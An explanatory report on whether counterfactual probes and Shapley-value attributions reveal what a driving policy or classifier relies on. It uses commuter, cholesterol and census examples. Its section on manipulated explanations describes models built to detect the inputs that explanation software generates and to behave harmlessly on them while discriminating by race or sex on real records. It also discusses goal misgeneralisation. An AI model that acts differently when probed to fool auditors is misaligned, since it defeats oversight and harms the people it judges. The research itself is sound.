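# Do implausible counterfactual test states misdiagnose what a policy relies on?

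## Testing what a policy relies on by changing its inputs

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The policy of a driving program is usually a neural network, whose millions of learned numbers don't show why it acts as it does. Researchers therefore try to find out what such a policy relies on by experimenting on it. In a *counterfactual probe*, they change one thing in the policy's input, its surroundings or its internals, and compare its behaviour before and after. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, did this with video from real drives. They erased one car or pedestrian at a time and had a trained driving model predict, each time, whether the driver would stop or go. They took the object whose removal left the model most confident of "Go" to be the reason for stopping.

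Such a test often puts the policy in a state unlike any it was trained on. A *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including where the cars are, what the traffic light shows and how fast everything is moving. The *training distribution* is the range of states that occurred in training, together with how often each occurred. States like these are called on-distribution, and all others off-distribution. A video with a car-shaped patch missing is off-distribution for most driving models, and no real street would produce it. If the model's behaviour changes on that video, the change may show what the model uses on real streets, but it may also be a reaction to the patch.

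### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose a commuter drives through the same junction every morning behind another car. The car in front always stops at red and goes at green, and the commuter has always done the same. A passenger wants to know whether the commuter is watching the light or the car.

Two cues with two values each make four combinations, but on these mornings the passenger has seen only two of them. Exactly four rules fit those observations.

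| Light | Car in front | Occurs on the commute | Light only | Car only | Stop for either | Stop only for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | still | yes | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| green | moving | yes | go | go | go | go |
| red | moving | no | stop | go | stop | go |
| green | still | no | go | stop | stop | go |

Watching a thousand more mornings would not rule out any of the four rules. Seeing one of the missing combinations would narrow them to two, and the passenger needs to see both to identify one. The "stop for either" column also shows why a probe that doesn't change the driver's behavior proves little. If the passenger could remove the front car while the light was red, this commuter would still stop, even though a stationary car is enough to make them stop at green. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with congested junctions, where removing the car in front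 may not change what the driver does because the light may also be red.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the general form of the passenger's problem "goal-environment ambiguity". Two goals are ambiguous if they recommend the same best behaviour in every training condition. The paper proves that if such goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent capable in training could produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is, and real training methods do favour some rules over others.

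Testing on fresh data from the same source does not show what a policy relies on either. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human, using images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human brakes. The network can predict the human's braking accurately from that light, but it fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. This example is an illustration, but the paper also reproduces measurements by Wang and colleagues from a video-game city. A network that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted unseen human driving better than one without it. When the two networks drove, the one given the path averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38, though both figures had a wide spread.

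The passenger lacks a case in which somebody *sets* a cue instead of observing it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(stop | car = still) is how often the commuter stops when the car in front happens to stand still, and P(stop | do(car = still)) is how often the commuter stops when somebody makes that car stand still, whatever the light shows. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the do-operation removes every arrow into the variable in a causal diagram. Here, that means the light no longer controls the car. If the commuter watches only the light and meets red on half of all mornings, the first probability is 1 and the second is one half.

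Sometimes the correlation breaks without a tester changing anything. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They call a layout "distinguishing" if a mouse that is perfect at reaching the corner can still do badly at getting the cheese. Such layouts are informative, but when they are rare enough in training, a corner-seeking mouse loses so little reward that training may not correct it. Testers may also wait a long time for such layouts to occur, so they usually build them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) builds such tests for image classifiers. Its "matched" test images keep the pairing of object and surface texture from training, while its "conflict" images give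 the object the texture of another class.

### Three kinds of strange state

Constructing the missing case puts the policy in a state it does not usually encounter. How much that matters depends on how the state differs from the usual ones.

An *impossible state* is one that contradicts the rules of the environment or the meanings of its parts. For example, a parked car can't be moving at 50 km/h, because "parked" means stationary. Green lights on both crossing roads are also impossible if the signal's wiring prevents them. Edited images often show impossible states too. If an edit removes the front car but leaves its shadow on the road, the image matches no arrangement of real objects.

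An *unreached state* is one that the rules allow but that the policy did not encounter in training. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, trained on typical road surfaces, that comes to a newly paved road. They also describe a small grid game in which the player must move right on every turn. The player can never get to the upper left corner from the fixed starting square, but the corner is a valid position from which the goal can be reached. Witty, Lee and colleagues expect a policy with a general grasp of its task to handle such states, but they don't expect it to act sensibly when the input is random pixels, which correspond to no state of the game.

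An *off-policy state* is one that is possible but that the policy under test would not produce. For example, a cautious commuter never ends up at full speed one metre behind another car, but other drivers do so daily, and a tester could arrange it. The tester would then learn something about how the commuter handles emergencies, but rather little about how they normally choose when to brake.

An off-policy state may also be one the policy never reached in training, or one it reached early on, before it learned to avoid it. Witty and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator often cannot tell which, because companies may share a finished agent without its training record.

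Both of the commuter's missing combinations are possible, since drivers run red lights and cars stall at green. Whether a test state is merely unreached or actually impossible depends on how the tester makes the change. If a friend driving the front car brakes at a green light, the result is an unreached state, but pasting a stationary car into a video may produce an impossible one. "Make the car in front stand still" describes both changes, so it is an *ambiguous intervention*, a change described too loosely to determine its effect.

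### Three questions about reliance

"What does this policy rely on?" can be a question about the computed function, about ordinary operation or about new conditions.

The function a policy computes depends on an input if there is any case in which changing that input alone changes the output. Conversely, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state that an input deserves no credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs take. That standard covers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Some versions of the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, use such combinations. Chen and colleagues relay the objection that this means testing a model on "impossible data points".

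Of all the features a policy could respond to, it relies in ordinary operation only on those that produce its behaviour in the states it actually meets. When two cues always vary together in those states, it is awkward to test which one the policy relies on, because changing one cue alone takes the policy out of ordinary operation. Much of the argument about counterfactual probes comes from this difficulty.

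Reliance in new conditions concerns what the policy will pursue once the old correlations fail, so the tester wants to know about the unusual states themselves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some on one shape and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not settled how an agent should choose, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairings. The agents had orderly preferences, in which shape tended to count for more than colour, so tests in unreached states can show clearly what a policy pursues.

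This kind of test needs a *competence check* to confirm that the policy still acts capably in the probe state. Friedl and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which says that in the new conditions the agent must do very badly at the intended goal while remaining fully capable of pursuing some other goal. A mouse that walks straight to an empty corner meets that definition, but one that bumps into walls may only be lost.

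The commuter example shows that the same test result can answer one question correctly and mislead on others. Suppose the commuter watches only the light, and a tester puts them in a driving simulator, shows a green light, and blanks out the car in front, leaving a grey hole over the road. The commuter brakes. The tester changed nothing else, so the function the commuter computes does make braking depend on what appears in that part of the view. But it would be wrong to conclude that the commuter takes the cue to go from the car in front on ordinary mornings, because the hole made them brake. It would also be wrong to predict that they will brake at green on a morning with no car ahead.

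Researchers have long had an argument of this kind over whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish which cue a classifier follows when the two conflict from how much it depends on each to recognise ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues had tested the first with images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, and convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier) mostly followed texture. Burgert and colleagues had tested the second by degrading one cue at a time. Their networks lost more accuracy when shape was degraded, which suggested that they relied more on shape.

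Both findings could be true, as they answer different questions. But Jiang and colleagues also found a fault in comparing the two kinds of damage, because scrambling shape might destroy more information than blurring texture. They estimated the damage with a ratio J, the spread between categories of image divided by the spread within them, and defined a damage score of 1 − J(degraded)/J(clean). At equal scores, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture. The result covers one way of blurring texture and one way of scrambling shape, and the score depends on hand-designed image features, so it probably won't settle the question.

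### Faithful verdicts and artefacts

Interpretability researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately represents a model's true reasoning process (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*). The same probe result can support a true conclusion and a false one, so this report applies the term to the conclusion. A *faithful verdict* is a conclusion from a probe that is true of the policy in the conditions the conclusion is about. An *artefact* is a result caused by the strangeness of the test state rather than by the feature under test. The commuter's braking at the grey hole is an artefact if the tester offers it as evidence about the car.

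Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain how artefacts arise in trained networks. They accept that when a tester replaces a feature in the input to one fixed model and the output changes, the replacement caused the change. They object to how people interpret that result. For example, a tester might take a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative, and measure a word's importance by swapping it for a special blank symbol and noting how far the model's confidence falls. The blank never appeared in that training, so the model did not learn from the training how to respond to it. Its answer depends largely on the random numbers it started with and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. The same test on a second model, with the same training data but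 a different random start, could yield a different importance for the word.

The test images may also be flawed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the standard images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In one of them, a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When they asked people to name the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a cleaner set of images they made. Convolutional networks free to choose any label named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither cue. The usual score doesn't reflect this because it is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either cue, so a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one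 with 80% and 20%.

One remedy is to train the policy on altered inputs like those used in the test, so that they are less strange to it. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most words blanked out. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models much steadier on such inputs. Li and colleagues erased random objects from some of their training videos. The share of cases in which their full model picked out the crossing vehicle that had made the human driver stop then rose from 39.9% to 49.2%. They erased objects only from videos in which the driver kept going, because for the others they could not say what the driver would have done without the object. Both changes to training produce a different model from the one ordinary training would have given, so the test results apply to the new model.

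The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and fill the gap realistically, for instance by using a second model to paint in an empty road. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which describes a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation", recommends this approach but notes that someone must then check the second model too.

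## Conditional and interventional Shapley values on two correlated inputs

Removing one cue at a time can miss what a driver uses, as with a commuter who stops for either cue. The Shapley value handles such cases by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit, even the smallest.

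To explain a model's output, researchers treat the inputs as the team and the output as the earnings. They need a *coalition function* v(S), the model's expected output when a tester knows only the inputs in the set S. With two inputs, the credits are:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

In the formula for φ₁, the first bracket is the change in v when input 1 is added before input 2, and the second is the change when it is added after. The credits φ₁ and φ₂ sum to v({1,2}) − v(∅), the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. With n inputs, the average is over more orders, and v must be defined for all 2ⁿ subsets.

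A trained network usually can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to choose a value for it. The *interventional* (or marginal) Shapley value keeps the known inputs xₛ and draws the unknown ones, X′, from the whole dataset, so that v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′)]. The *conditional* Shapley value draws the unknown inputs only from cases that match the known ones, so that v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′) | Xₛ = xₛ]. Suppose the tester of the commuter knows that the light is red and has to fill in whether the car is moving. The conditional form always fills in a stationary car, while the interventional form fills in a moving car half the time, a state that has never occurred on the commute.

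### Three models that agree on every input that occurs

Let x₁ be the light (1 for red, 0 for green) and x₂ the car in front (1 for stopped, 0 for moving), and let the output be how hard the driver brakes, with 1 for an ordinary stop. Each input is 1 half the time. On a real road the two inputs can differ, but suppose here that they always match. Then (1,0) and (0,1) are impossible states.

The model f = x₁ uses only the light, and g = x₂ uses only the car. A third model, k = x₁ + 10·x₂·(1−x₁), adds a term to f that is zero unless the light is green and the car is still. The table shows the credit for the light and the car at (1,1) under these three models and under the "stop for either" and "stop only for both" rules.

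| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,1) | Output at (1,0), impossible | Output at (0,1), impossible | Interventional credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: light only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| g: car only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| k | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | (−2, 2.5) | (¼, ¼) |
| Either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

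In the interventional calculation for f, the average output is v(∅) = ½. Knowing the light gives v({1}) = 1. Knowing only the car gives v({2}) = ½, the average of f(1,1) = 1 and f(0,1) = 0. So φ₁ = ½·½ + ½·½ = ½ and φ₂ = 0. In the conditional calculation, a stationary car implies a red light, so v({2}) rises to 1. Each input then adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets the average, ¼.

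The same reasoning gives conditional scores of (¼, ¼) for every model that outputs 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), because either input reveals the other. The interventional scores for k are extreme because v({2}) is 5.5, the average of k(1,1) = 1 and k(0,1) = 10. This gives φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 5.5) = −2 and φ₂ = ½(5.5 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 2.5.

In general, if a model outputs a at (1,0) and b at (0,1), its interventional credits at (1,1) are (1 + a − b)/4 for the light and (1 + b − a)/4 for the car. The split therefore depends entirely on the model's outputs at the two impossible inputs. The models f and g differ only on those inputs, and k's scores result from its output at one of them, so a tester who discards both inputs to moderate k's scores can no longer tell f from g.

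The formula also shows a limit of the interventional form that is unrelated to strangeness. The scores depend only on the difference between a and b, so the "either" and "both" rules get identical scores. A model with a = 6 and b = 5 would score (½, 0), just like f, although its braking jumps from 1 to 6 when the front car starts moving at a red light. Zero interventional credit therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores an input, even though an ignored input always gets zero.

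The interventional scores for f and g correctly describe the computed function, even though they rely on states that can't occur. Whether the scores for k mislead depends on what the tester concludes from them. When x₁ is 0, k's output changes sharply with x₂, so the tester can correctly conclude that k depends on the car. But the light's score of −2 suggests that the red light made k brake less, even though k brakes exactly when the light is red in every state that occurs. The score is therefore an artefact when used to explain an ordinary stop. If (0,1) were possible but unreached, because a real car can stall at green, the same score would be a useful warning that k will brake hard there.

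### Whether an unused input may get credit

Much of the dispute concerns SHAP, a popular software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined credit in the conditional form but approximated it with the interventional form by assuming that inputs are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional form is the the right one and that it is a mistake to try to improve on it by estimating the conditional form more accurately. Their example is the model f, which does not use x₂, although the conditional form gives x₂ a quarter-point of credit.

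Their argument is causal. They distinguish the features of the real object from the numbers fed into the program. The real features may influence one another or share a cause, but a tester can change each number without changing the others. To find what x₁ does to the output, the tester should therefore fix x₁ and let x₂ vary as it does in the data overall. This is the do-operation, with the program's inputs as the causes and its output as the effect, so it doesn't test whether lights cause cars to stop.

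Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed out, without the causal argument, that the conditional form can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. According to Chen and colleagues, the pair proposed an extra axiom, called Dummy, to rule this out. Shapley's own rules don't rule it out because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, they deny credit to a player who adds nothing to the coalition function, not to an input the model ignores. In the conditional calculation for f, learning x₂ raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so x₂ adds something to the coalition function. Shapley's rules therefore don't determine which form to use.

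Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) make the main case for the conditional form in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Their "manifold" is roughly the set of inputs that the data can produce. When inputs constrain one another, many different formulas give the same outputs on that set, as f, g and k do. Conditional credit is the same for all of them, while interventional credit depends on which formula training happened to produce. Frye and colleagues see this as a danger because a developer can pick the formula whose interventional credit looks best.

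They tested this on US census records, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained the network further, with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new version made the same prediction as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its average interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits of the two versions were similar.

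Frye and colleagues count the zero as an error, but whether it is one depends on what an auditor wants to know. Zero is about right as a measure of whether the network still reads the column marked "sex", since the penalty trained it not to. But it is badly misleading if the auditor wants to know whether men and women get different predictions, because nearly all the predictions are the same as before and other columns can stand in for sex. The conditional score avoids this second mistake but doesn't show whether the developer removed the direct dependence.

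In another experiment, they trained a model to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no inputs about other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those inputs and credited each drug with the accuracy it added on average. These credits agreed with the conditional credits of the single full model. So for a model that predicts well, conditional credit measures how informative each input is about the answer, which is largely a property of the data.

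Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both forms and call the choice between them a "catch-22". They object, among other things, that listing a redundant input changes the credit under the conditional form. Suppose the commuter's dashboard repeats the colour of the light. The model f hasn't changed, but there are now three inputs that each reveal the other two, and the light's credit falls from ¼ to ⅙. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive input if only one auditor also listed a perfect stand-in for it.

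Their example against the interventional form is a dataset in which a column X₃ is the product of X₁ and X₂. Filling in X₃ independently of the other two almost always produces a row where X₃ is not their product, and the model has learned little about such rows. The interventional form also has more than one version. Janzing and colleagues draw the unknown inputs together, which preserves the relations among them, while an earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each one separately. The choice makes no difference for f, but for k, drawing separately also lets impossible inputs into the average output, which raises v(∅) from ½ to 3 and changes the scores from (−2, 2.5) to (−3.25, 1.25).

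Some of their objections apply even when inputs are independent and every test state is realistic. If a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same credit, however large or small its value. In another example, a model has a single input x that averages 0, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, and the input gets a credit of +2. That person might conclude that raising x would help, but doing so would lower the output. So even with realistic test states, a tester may not be able to predict from Shapley values how a policy will respond to a particular change.

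Chen and colleagues reply that each form has its use. They trained a linear model to predict whether borrowers would default, then set up to ten of each applicant's highest-credited inputs to their averages, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional credit equals its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what resetting the input removes from the model's output. The result still shows why a rejected applicant would want the interventional form, since changing an input that the model doesn't use can't help.

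For the opposite case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group, and sometimes missed the gene that affected the response. Conditional Shapley values spread credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes, which helps a biologist who is looking for genes to test and doesn't much care which ones the model used.

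Chen and colleagues also show that conditional Shapley values can give credit to a variable the model never receives. Using health records from 25,535 people, they built a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the Shapley calculation but not to the model, it received conditional credit and the credit of the other four variables fell.

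Choosing between the two methods by purpose settles much of the dispute, but the commuter's passenger has a third purpose: to predict what the driver will do when the cues no longer occur together. Conditional credit doesn't help with that here, but interventional credit can if the states it constructs resemble those the driver will meet.

### Manipulated explanations

Interventional credit depends partly on outputs that an ordinary accuracy test never examines, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real records solely by a sensitive feature such as race. They also trained a detector to recognise the spliced records that explanation software generates, using real records with randomly altered features as examples. Whenever the detector flagged a record as spliced, the model switched to harmless columns. All its decisions about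 real people were discriminatory, but the explanations were based mostly on its harmless outputs for spliced records.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, repeated the attack on two datasets, changing only one thing: they let the harmless columns correlate with race. One dataset covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the other covers crime in US communities, with the white share of the population as the sensitive feature. On 500 unseen records from each dataset, both the interventional and conditional forms ranked a harmless column first more often than race. Both were wrong about the model's ordinary operation, because on real records it used only race. The strange records had distorted the interventional values, while the conditional form had attributed importance to the harmless columns because they correlated with race.

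The interventional form can go wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. Hooker and Mentch studied a related family of methods, which shuffle an input's values between records and measure the effect. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary of that work, the shuffling creates unlikely or impossible combinations, and the importance scores are highly sensitive to how the model extrapolates to them. The model k could easily arise this way, because training never penalises an output of 10 at an input that never occurs.

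Conditional Shapley values may also be open to manipulation. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a network on census income data after adding a bias in favour of one sex. They then retrained it to have the opposite bias on unrealistic inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test records. The interventional credit for sex turned negative, while the conditional credit kept its sign but fell by more than half.

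This seems to contradict Frye and colleagues, who showed that models with the same outputs on the data get the same conditional credit. Both results can hold because Frye and colleagues require the models to agree on every input that can occur, while Yeh and colleagues allow them to differ on inputs that are possible but rare. Suppose one value of an input appears in one record in 10,000. The conditional form explains such a record by averaging over the few others that share the value, so a developer who changes the model on those records can completely change the explanation while hardly affecting the model's accuracy.

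The experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics, though. Conditional credit needs an estimate of how inputs occur together, and for one of the two estimation methods, Yeh and colleagues attacked the model and also retrained the network that the tester uses to make this estimate. The retraining would have been hard to notice, because the network's average error on held-out data went from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

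### Two compromises

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap. Like the interventional form, it fixes the known inputs and draws the others from all the data, but it then discards any combination outside a chosen region Z and averages over the rest. Z might contain every input whose probability density exceeds some threshold. Changes to the model outside Z then can't affect the credit.

A test of ManifoldShap used two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that relied only on the first. The interventional form correctly gave the first input more credit at all 500 points. ManifoldShap wrongly favoured the second input at 4% of the points, and the conditional form did so at more than 30%. When the model was altered outside a region that held 99.9% of the data, the interventional form favoured the second input at more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so at about 10%. ManifoldShap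 therefore gives up some accuracy about which inputs the model uses in order to be less affected by the model's odd behaviour away from the data. The tester controls this trade-off by choosing the size of Z.

Yeh and colleagues keep every combination but multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input. Their coalition function is v(S) = f(z)·p(z), where z takes the known inputs from the case being explained and the rest from a fixed reference case. An absurd output at a nearly impossible input therefore gets almost no weight. In their census test, the credit this method gave to sex barely changed after the manipulation.

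The drawback is that the scores explain f multiplied by p, rather than f itself. Taufiq and colleagues give an example of this problem with two independent, normally distributed inputs and the model exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone, so a version of the method that averages over reference cases gives no credit to x₁, the only input the model uses.

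Yeh and colleagues found a milder version of the same drawback in a test on photographs. They deleted the highest-credited pixels from 50 images and scored how fast the model's output fell, with lower scores being better. Their method scored 0.549, against 0.504 for an interventional form that fills in missing inputs from a single reference case. Their method did better only when they measured output multiplied by density, scoring 0.207 against 0.27.

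Neither compromise shows whether the commuter watches the light or the car. If Z contains only the inputs that occur, ManifoldShap discards (1,0) and (0,1), so its coalition function equals the conditional one. In Yeh and colleagues' method, with (0,0) as the reference case, the impossible inputs have zero density, so v({1}) and v({2}) are both 0 while v({1,2}) is ½. Both methods give (¼, ¼) for f, g and k. They avoid the wild scores of k by ignoring the impossible inputs, but f and g differ only on those inputs.

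### Shapley scores in the hands of analysts

People who read these scores may not notice which form they have. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's risk score, sometimes with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The screen looked the same for every variant, so any difference between variants came from the scores.

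None of the eight variants reliably made reviewers more accurate. With conditional scores, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those with no explanation (standard error 0.19), but the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times as high, the largest increase of any variant. The interventional variant that samples the unknown inputs jointly had no clear effect on confidence. Reviewers found the variant that fills in each unknown input separately, and so ignores all correlations, the clearest, with odds 1.52 times the average.

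The study covered tables of financial, medical and demographic data, and its reviewers didn't have to work out which of two correlated inputs a model used. The results still suggest that clarity and confidence are poor guides to an explanation's quality. A tester who shows colleagues a conditional score may make them surer of a decision without improving it.

### Policies that choose their own states

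A policy influences which states it encounters next, whereas a model that predicts income has no influence on which records it receives. For example, a driver who brakes early rarely sees another car close up. Any Shapley calculation for a policy therefore has to specify which policy's states supply the missing inputs.

Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) without allowing for correlated inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, instead use the conditional form, with the states that the policy itself visits. If a tester knows only the features in a set C, the coalition function for an action a is π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′|s_C)·π(a|s′), where π(a|s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s′, and p(s′|s_C) is how often the policy is in state s′ when the known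 features have their values in s. The sum leaves out impossible states and possible states that the policy never visits.

They also warn against explaining the wrong part of an agent. Many agents estimate future reward separately from the rule that chooses actions. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the estimate for one square gives the vertical position a credit of −0.5 because that square is further from the goal. Yet the agent would go north whatever it knew about its position. Conversely, a driver who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise relies on the sign, but if both routes are equally short, the sign doesn't affect how well the driver does. Their 2025 paper therefore separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

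Conditional Shapley values can't reveal that a policy relies on the wrong one of two correlated cues if the cues always agree in the states the policy visits. The calculation uses only the policy's actions in those states, where a policy that follows the light acts identically to one that follows the car.

If the cues sometimes disagree, the conditional form can in principle tell the two apart. Suppose the light and the front car disagree in a fraction ε of states, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. For the driver who watches only the light, v({2}) is 1 − ε, because the light is red in only that fraction of the states where the car is stationary. The conditional credits at (1,1) become ¼ + ε/2 for the light and ¼ − ε/2 for the car, a gap of ε. If the cues disagree in one state out of 50, the credits are 0.26 and 0.24. A tester would need very accurate estimates to trust a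 gap that small. The cues that cause the most trouble rarely disagree, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong.

Estimation is harder still with continuous features such as speed and position. Averaging over recorded states that match the known features exactly fails when no two states share a value for any feature, because knowing any one feature then picks out a single state. As Yeh and colleagues note, every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Practical methods have to smooth over similar states or train another model to fill the gaps, and the resulting errors could easily exceed ε.

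In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use conditional Shapley values for a lunar-landing simulation and two Atari games, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *RoadRunner*. They ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes and computed credit over the states it visited. In the landing simulation, vertical speed got the most credit under all three training algorithms, and altitude came second under two of them. Speed and altitude are correlated when a lander slows as it descends, so some of the credit given to one may belong to the other.

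One of their results shows another limit of relying on visited states. A policy trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action in all 173,506 recorded *Ms. Pac-Man* states, and every feature got negligible credit. That is correct for those states, since nothing in them changed the policy's action. But the scores would be just as low for a policy that would act differently as soon as something new appeared on the screen.

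The network that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on could produce the same result. Suppose it uses no other cue and starts with the light off. It never brakes, so the light never comes on, and the light's conditional credit is zero even though the light alone determines whether the network brakes. The interventional credit is also zero if it is computed from the same states, because it only recombines values that have occurred, and the light was never on.

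Qian and colleagues also trained simpler models to copy each policy's choices in the states it visited. As with f and g, a copy can match the policy in those states while using a different cue. In the landing simulation, a decision tree matched one policy's action in 78% of states, and a logistic regression matched it in 73%. When the copies flew the lander themselves, their own actions determined which states came next. The tree then earned 45.6% of the original policy's score, despite its closer match, and the regression earned 198.4%.

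The formula with ε also suggests a way to get an informative score without impossible inputs. If a tester can change the environment so that the light and the car disagree in half of all states, the two cues become independent. For the driver who watches only the light, the conditional and interventional Shapley values are then both ½ for the light and 0 for the car. But these scores describe how the policy acts in the changed environment, not the original one.

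## Changes that can be made in more than one way: cholesterol and names on résumés

A tester can make the light and the front car disagree by having a friend brake at green or by having an editor paste a stationary car into a video. These may get different reactions, partly because the pasted car looks strange. But an ambiguous intervention can mislead even when every state it produces is ordinary, as an example from medicine shows.

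### Two routes to medium cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine a population in which LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Researchers don't know this and measure only total cholesterol, which is medium when one kind is high and the other is low. The table gives the risks in this example and in a revised version.

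| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease | Risk in the revised example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is 0.1 if the doctor does this with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The average risk in the population is 0.484, so setting total cholesterol to medium can greatly lower or raise a typical patient's risk, depending on how it is done.

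A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If its drug happens to raise HDL and lower LDL, researchers will measure a risk of 0.1 and have no sign that another drug could have produced 0.8. Observing people who already have medium cholesterol gives a third figure, 0.61, because those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 32 to 12. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report any single figure without a warning. A researcher could instead report both risks, weight them by how likely each way of changing cholesterol is, or answer "can't tell".

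In the revised example, both routes to medium cholesterol give a heart disease risk of 0.3. The effect on heart disease is then *determinate*, meaning it is the same however the doctor makes the change, and the researchers can safely ignore the two kinds of cholesterol. But setting total cholesterol to medium still has an ambiguous effect on the example's "Disease 1", which has a probability of 0.9 in people with high HDL and 0.2 in people with low HDL.

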